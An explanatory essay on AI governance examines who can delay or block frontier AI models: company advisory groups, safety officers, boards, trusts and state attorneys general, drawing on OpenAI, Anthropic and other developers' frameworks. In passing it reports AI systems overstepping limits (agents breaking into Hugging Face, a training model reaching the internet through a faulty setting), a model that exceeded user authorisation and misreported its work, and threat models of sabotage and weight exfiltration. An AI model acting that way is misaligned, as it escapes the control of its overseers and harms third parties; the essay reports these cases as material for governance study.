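# Who can impose safety requirements on AI systems over objections

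## What it means to impose a safety requirement

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and the results sometimes give staff a reason to delay a release or add a safeguard. If people disagree about whether to do so, someone has to decide. A designated authority is a person or body that can set a safety requirement that others must follow even if they disagree with it. Some of these authorities are inside the companies, including safety officers, chief executives and board committees, and others are in government. Who holds this authority matters most for frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, because nobody has much experience of what they can do.

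In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new frontier model on Tuesday. Its safety staff have run the usual tests, and one result worries them. In a handful of several hundred trials, the model refused to write attack code, then wrote it after some coaxing. The safety staff want two more weeks to find out how easily an outsider could get the same result. The product team, which builds the model and is responsible for releasing it, objects because customers already know the release date, the failures were rare, and a filter already blocks most requests of this kind.

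### Four degrees of power

Whether the model goes out on Tuesday depends on the head of safety's powers. If she can only advise, she writes a memo asking for a two-week delay, and the head of the product team releases the model on Tuesday anyway if the memo doesn't persuade him. He may owe her a reply, and the memo may embarrass him later, but she can't hold the release. OpenAI's safety advisers have about this much power on paper, since the company's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leadership approve or reject their recommendations.

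A safety reviewer has more power when a release requires her signature. The company cannot release the model until she signs, so the product team has to persuade her that it is safe enough, rather than her having to prove it dangerous. But she has this power only where the company's procedure calls for a signature. If nobody thought to require one for changes to the filter after release, she cannot block those changes. Someone above her may also be able to grant a waiver, a recorded decision to let a system go ahead without meeting a requirement. Her refusal would then delay the release only briefly.

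With a veto, she can stop the release whenever she learns of a problem. But the model now ships unless she acts, so she has to learn of the problem in time. She also can't choose what happens after the veto. The product team might offer three days of testing and a stricter filter. She can refuse that too, and repeated refusals will probably get her something close to the test she wanted, but the product team writes each offer. The team can also decide not to release the model, which would leave her question unanswered.

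Directive power is the power to order a specific measure. For example, a safety official might specify a test, its length, and the people and computers it needs, and the product team would have to run it. She could veto a release because of a doubt, but to order a test she also has to know which test would resolve it. Directive power does not always include a veto, so an official might be able to order a two-week test but be unable to delay the release while it runs.

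Developers set out some of these powers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a company tests for, which safeguards those dangers trigger and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such frameworks.

### Where in a model's life the power applies

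A safety requirement could govern at least four separate decisions by a developer: whether to start training a model, keep training it, let staff use it, and release it to the public. If the head of safety wins a two-week delay in release, for example, the company's own engineers may keep using the model during that time, and may already have used it for months.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on tests at release. Manufacturers crash-test a car before they sell it because the buyer carries most of the danger, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never buy it, even before it goes on sale. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An employee can misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals its developer did not intend, during training or while staff use it, and might sabotage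 research or copy its own weights out of the company's control.

Stopping later does not undo all of this. Withdrawing a model from public service prevents outsiders from misusing it through that service, and ending internal use prevents employees from misusing it. But a trained model sitting idle on a server can still be stolen, as METR points out. And once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, as Just Security notes of the industry's openly released models. A veto before training therefore protects against some risks, such as theft, that a veto at release cannot.

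When METR published this in January 2025, misbehaviour during training could be treated as a forecast, but the events of 2026 make that hard. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account, a research model still in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Someone who could only refuse a public release could have done nothing about the September breach.

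OpenAI has since moved some control earlier, to the training stage. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after that breach, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that each senior leader who reviews the documents can veto the run.

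Internal deployment is harder to cover. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They describe staff using "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can write experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that develop them, and some perhaps only there. No release decision arises for a model that is only used internally. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a dedicated board to oversee internal use.

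Existing rules cover this stage unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". California and New York have passed laws that address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that these laws leave key words such as "extensively" undefined. A bill in the US Congress would provide for enforcement only once a developer releases a system.

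The kind of power matters as well as its timing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Requiring a signature works well at these transitions but much less well in the months between them, because engineers adjust internal systems continuously and, as Kwon and Casper note, no release schedule forces them to pause and review their work. During those months, someone needs a veto they can use at any time and a way to learn when to use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that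 the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

### Why the two sides may never agree

An imposed requirement may be necessary because sensible colleagues can look at the same test results and disagree about whether to delay a release for more tests. In an invented example, a two-week delay costs the company $20 million in sales. The flaw could let outsiders do $5 billion of damage, of which $500 million would come back to the company through lawsuits and lost customers. The extra tests are worthwhile for the company only if the chance that they prevent the damage is above 4%, but for everyone taken together the threshold is 0.4%. If the chance is between 0.4% and 4%, the product team will want to skip the tests and the public will want them done, even if both agree on every fact.

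The two sides probably won't agree on the facts either. A few failures in several hundred trials might mean a 5% chance of disaster or a 0.1% chance, and the way to find out is to run the two weeks of testing they are arguing about.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training on safety grounds, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that its most capable models would need no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the difference could put them on different release timetables. Both may have been right, since their models were different, but an outsider had no easy way to tell.

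OpenAI reported that new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and said that monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. It later said that a pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. OpenAI was arguing for common standards at the time, so it had reason to stress the disadvantages of acting alone. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The delays and competitive disadvantage that OpenAI describes create an incentive to do this, whether or not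 a court accepts the allegation.

Company law offers a partial remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The directors must also consider the people the business affects, which *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains in Anthropic's case. Directors of the company in the example could therefore count the $4.5 billion of damage that would fall on others, but they would still decide how much weight to give it.

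An authority that pays none of the $20 million can make the opposite mistake, because it has reason to demand the tests at any chance of damage above zero. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the tests would avert $500,000 of expected damage and cost forty times as much. The product team also knows what its filter catches and which customers depend on the model, while a distant official with a day to decide may know neither.

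Critics saw both faults in an American intervention of June 2026. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing sources, that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the software security firm Veracode, told Fortune (2026) that companies used the same models to find flaws in their own code, so the order hurt defenders as well as attackers. He would have told Anthropic about the jailbreak and let it fix the problem. Wysopal may have underrated the danger, but that is hard to judge because, as he also complained, the government had not made its reasoning public.

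### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other businesses have needed overseers who understand the work and are independent enough to object to it. They usually use the three lines model, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) publishes the best-known version. One group takes and manages the risk day to day, another supports and challenges that work, and internal auditors check both. Under the IIA's model, the governing body, typically a board of directors, is ultimately accountable for governance.

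*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide responsibility for risk. In the Tuesday dispute, the product team and its managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer, are responsible for managing the risk. The auditors take no side in the dispute. They assess whether the company's tests and reviews work and report to the directors, who serve part-time and would otherwise learn about the company's risks only from the executives they supervise. The head of safety is harder to place. Her job resembles the overseers', but Schuett would rather give that role to a risk management team under a chief risk officer, because technical safety and ethics teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

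The model doesn't specify who prevails when the product team and the overseers disagree. Schuett counts a company's lawyers among the overseers only if they support the people running the risk and have no power to decide. On that reading, the overseers advise. If the product team ignores them, the chief risk officer can go to the chief executive or the board's risk committee, and whoever has authority there decides.

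Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the arrangement reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey across 166 countries said that their organisations followed it. The closest evidence he cites is a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. That survey covers only internal audit, and perceived declines are weak evidence. He also reports critics' complaints that overseers often lack the skill to challenge the people they watch, see only what those people choose to show them, and come to share their appetite for risk if they work too closely with them. Critics also complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett still thinks the model would probably expose some gaps that AI companies now miss. In 2022 he could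 find no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it.

### Who might hold the authority

The candidates differ in how far they stand from the product team.

- A chief executive can settle the dispute as part of running the company.
- A safety officer or advisory group can hold whatever power the company's own rules grant, from advice to a veto.
- A board of directors can set requirements through a committee or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, four days before he returned.
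- A trust can appoint and remove directors, a power that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has over four of the company's seven seats, according to Stokel-Walker.
- A regulator can impose requirements on every developer that the law places under its supervision.
- A state attorney general can take a developer to court, or negotiate conditions with it.
- An official inside a government agency can approve or stop the AI systems that the agency itself uses.

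## Safety officers and advisory groups under the chief executive

At most AI developers, the people who assess a model's dangers work for the chief executive, who makes the final decision or leaves it to another senior manager. The companies' safety frameworks describe this process, some in far more detail than others.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that might lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

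Under the framework's second version (April 2025), staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG can ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

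OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot gain time for tests by working slowly, because the company's leadership can decide without it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve renewable one-year terms. A chief executive is probably more willing to follow advice from people he chose, but a member who keeps recommending delay depends on him for another term.

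The SAG itself decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear, and it approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could occur. The power to decide whether the framework applies could matter a good deal, because a model outside it needs no Safeguards Report. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. An executive who rejected a recommendation to delay would therefore know that colleagues could find out. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review the executive's decision.

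In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Three months earlier, when it published a separate document on compliance with new laws, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach. The 2025 framework has the SAG review every release it covers, but in its account of its safety process in November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be careless drafting, or some decisions may no longer reach the SAG.

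### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Their decision is tied to a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Amodei and the officer receive the draft and the criticisms, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

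The officer also approves individual decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, receives complaints that the company has broken the policy, and interprets its wording. The approvals matter because not every model has a Risk Report. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not require staff to stop using the model in the meantime, so a refusal by the officer may be the only check on it.

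The officer has more formal power than the SAG, because a chief executive can reject the SAG's recommendation but needs the officer's approval for decisions the two must make together. However, Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If Amodei wanted to release a model and the officer refused, the officer could cite the requirement that both approve. Amodei might still be able to release it by appointing a more willing officer, unless the board stopped him.

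The officer's personal standing may therefore matter as much as the written powers. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who succeeded Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer. Both are cofounders. A cofounder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a hired manager can, and a senior scientist will understand the test results. But such a scientist also has a stake in the research that the policy might require the officer to delay.

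The two signatures are not enough if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is an argument that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the version that introduced this arrangement, describes a lower threshold for requiring their approval, a decision based partly on such an argument. Under the current wording, somebody has to judge whether the argument played a major role, presumably the chief executive and the officer, since they receive the report first.

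### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that describe their decision chains more briefly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its danger thresholds. The company can release the model for general use only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. Google names three councils that might do such reviews, including an AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind. This requirement would let a council hold up a release. How often a council would do so over the objections of senior executives depends on who sits on it.

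Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the release decision to a leadership team. Research and product teams first review the remaining risk, with other reviewers as needed, so some reviewers belong to the teams that want to ship the model. The leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) requires staff to send test results and a written recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. The recommendation must make the case that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A risk owner is responsible for reducing the danger, but that responsibility does not in itself include the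 right to refuse a release.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff, then the SAG | The SAG | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance council |
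| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | The same teams | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model | Staff, in a written case for release | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates |
| xAI | Risk owners | Risk owners | Management |

### Waivers and rivals

A company can follow every step of its decision process and still release a model that falls short of its own standard. At OpenAI, the chief executive can allow this simply by accepting the remaining risk, which is in effect a waiver, although the framework does not use the word. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning on major releases, but it can redact parts of it.

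When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits either to keep the safeguard in place or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. The board, the trust and the public might therefore learn of a departure months after it began.

Anthropic has also relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. In October 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The company still says on its policy page that the delay allowed better tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones (Anthropic, 2026). These reasons are sensible, but the staff who missed the deadline and the people who relaxed it worked for the same management, and no outsider had to approve the change.

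OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

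When OpenAI introduced these terms in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. AI safety and security experts disagreed about the revised framework, and some commended OpenAI.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model writes attack code for anyone who asks, a strict filter on OpenAI's model mostly inconveniences honest users. But a company that only has to stay more protective than the least careful developer could drop most of its safeguards and still comply. If several companies reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the level for all of them. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but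 OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether that condition is met.

Rivals can influence the SAG's advice even when nobody invokes the clause, because under the framework the group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's framework has a looser provision, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

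### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would promptly reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. These commitments did not depend on what competitors did.

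Version 3.0 ended this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. It argues that this is a collective action problem, because society's risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

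The new policy retains some promises to delay, under conditions that refer to competitors. These promises apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
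- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Critics replied that Anthropic was withdrawing a promise people had relied on. One recalled that when asked about the company's vaguer assurances that it would not push AI capabilities forward, employees had contrasted them with the scaling policy and invited him to hold the company to that policy. Another pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version of the policy for Anthropic, had earlier written a report in favour of "if-then" commitments. Under these, a developer promises specific safeguards if its models reach specific abilities.

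Anthropic's argument has some force, because if it is one of five developers with equally dangerous models, its pause removes at most a fifth of the danger, and less if its customers move to the others. But the critics are right that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company will most want to be released from it. The replacement promises are also hard to trigger. They require clear or strong evidence about what competitors have built and how they protect it, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

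The change also weakened the Responsible Scaling Officer's position in a dispute with the chief executive. Under the old policy, the officer could refuse to approve a model because required safeguards were missing, and the chief executive would have had to change or break the policy. Under the new one, the company weighs a model's risks against its benefits, so the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks are greater. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that gives the officer no rule to cite.

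### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's 2025 framework. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Since OpenAI writes that standard, it also decides when the halt can end.

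Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The company continued the rest, including the tests that would determine the model's capability level. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, as saying that staff with training runs affected by the tighter rules were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs complied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached Critical and needed stronger safeguards.

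Glaese's remark describes a real constraint on research teams, some of which presumably wanted to continue. It does not show whether she could have imposed the stop if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had opposed it. OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face breach, so he had strong reasons to agree.

OpenAI went further with its next model, announcing on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting at difficult tasks. A model that respects its limits too readily may give up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier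 models at persisting.

OpenAI has not said who made the decision, what the SAG recommended or whether anyone objected. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or his delegate had the final say, so Jain could not have held the model back against Altman's wishes. Altman may well have needed little persuading, because an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a bad product, and the product team had its own reasons to fix it. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to delay.

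### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's largest voluntary delay came from the chief executive himself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused the release of its next model.

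Amodei added a trial restriction on internal use, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, though he wants a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

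Nobody inside the company is known to have objected, and Nolan does not report what part the Responsible Scaling Officer played. Amodei called the decision proactive, said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and did not present it as required by the scaling policy. It came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The decision supports the company's claim that it might still pause voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the chief executive does not want to pause.

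Investors also reacted better to the delay than one might have expected. Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq earlier that month, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, particularly as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company was also under pressure from safety researchers it had once counted as allies. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei may have had commercial and reputational reasons to delay as well as safety ones.

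### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

An advisory group depends on the people who test the models and write the reports it reads. At OpenAI, much of this work belonged to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

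In both accounts, senior staff take charge of separate dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI said that these leaders all report to Jain. The accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a view of all the risks together. That could matter if a model's cyber and research skills were each tolerable alone but could be combined to get around OpenAI's controls.

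OpenAI had changed who managed its safety work a few weeks earlier. Johannes Heidecke, who led it, left in July. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report on an internal memo in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Jain replaced him, at first temporarily, and Glaese took charge of the safety department in a job that now covered both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining the two would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models, products and launches.

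Chen has a point, because safety engineers who hear about a design early can easily change it, rather than only object when it is nearly finished. But the merger put the head of safety under an executive who is responsible for research progress. If Jain wanted a delay and Glaese did not, the disagreement might end before the SAG or Altman heard of it.

The team had also changed leaders often. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness within its Safety Systems team at up to $555,000 a year plus equity, CIOL reported. The high pay suggests that the company took the job seriously, but it does not give the holder a veto, and under the framework the chief executive also decides the work's staffing and budget. No public account identifies who ordered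 the July changes or whether anyone on the team objected.

### GPT-4 in India

A rule that requires approval can fail if a team goes ahead without asking. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review important new models before either company made them available to users. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release after it found out.

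Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used the model. It then acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had reviewed and approved the tests only afterwards. It is not publicly known who at Microsoft decided to begin them. There is also no report of a safety officer objecting beforehand, which may be because nobody told the board about the tests in advance.

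In principle the board was stronger than the SAG because the companies were supposed to wait for its approval, but the engineers running Bing could start a test without it. The approval requirement would have worked better if Microsoft's systems had blocked unapproved models, or if the companies had agreed in advance on a penalty for skipping the review. Late approval also put the board in a difficult position, because to refuse it would have had to declare a test that had already happened unsafe and confront a partner that OpenAI depended on for money and computing power.

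### The case for a chief risk officer

Schuett proposes that AI companies have a chief risk officer, as banks and insurers already do. This senior executive manages no product and has the main job of finding out what could go wrong and making sure the people in charge know. At an AI company, the officer would combine information now divided among specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour. Access to the board would also let the officer raise a disagreement that the chief executive would rather keep private.

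*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues, surveyed specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 specialists invited, 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 statements they rated, including statements that the companies should have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. Support was highest for measures such as risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, each of which 98% of respondents endorsed at least somewhat.

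The survey is good evidence that respondents widely supported these practices, but the researchers chose whom to invite, and almost half of those invited did not answer. Respondents also did not have to trade one measure against another or consider its cost, so agreeing was easy. And a company could satisfy the statement about a chief risk officer by appointing one who only gives advice, because the statement did not cover whether the officer should be able to overrule the chief executive.

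A chief risk officer hired from a bank would be open to the complaint that overseers often lack the skill to challenge the people they watch. Technical staff could partly make up for this, and so could giving the job to a scientist like Kaplan.

The officer's independence is harder to secure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommended in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank publicly disclose a removal. Under such a rule, a chief executive could still reject the officer's advice, but could not replace the officer for giving it without that approval and public disclosure. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy contains a rule like this.

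## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given people outside management some power over a chief executive who ignores safety staff. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. A trust can replace most of Anthropic's board, but it has to rely on the directors it chooses for almost everything else.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

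OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a stronger role for the board's Safety and Security Committee. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and together with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. It would also approve a new framework with criteria for launching models. But these powers came from OpenAI's own board, which could presumably take them back.

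Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit to run charitable projects. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could press for a different plan. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a year-and-a-half investigation and extensive negotiations.

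Under the plan that California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remained part of the foundation, so the company's shareholders cannot dismiss its members.

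### The California memorandum

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office, dated 27 October 2025, covers the foundation's power over safety in paragraphs 8 to 11.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security, paragraph 8 allows them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by SSC members, and it appears in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

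In the hypothetical dispute over a two-week delay, directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $20 million in lost sales against the harm to outsiders, but OpenAI's directors would have to leave the lost sales out. They could still count what users lose by waiting, since a useful model also serves the mission, and they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A director who sincerely believed that a new model would speed up medical research could therefore vote to release it despite a worrying test result.

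Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum defines this right by reference to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether every major release needs the committee's approval, as an approval right would ordinarily require, or whether the company may go ahead unless the committee objects.

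Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors receive, including any extra material on safety. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair. It does not require any other member of the committee to stay off the company's board.

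The strongest power is in paragraph 11, which lets the SSC require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, if tests placed a model just below the High threshold for cyberattacks, Altman could release it without breaking OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee could still order a stricter filter or stop the release, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule.

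It is less clear whether the committee can stop work before release. It oversees both the development and deployment of models, but the most severe measure paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release. If its power ends there, the committee could not stop a training run or prevent staff from using a model. The approval right in paragraph 9 might let it do so, depending on the unpublished contract. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release decision.

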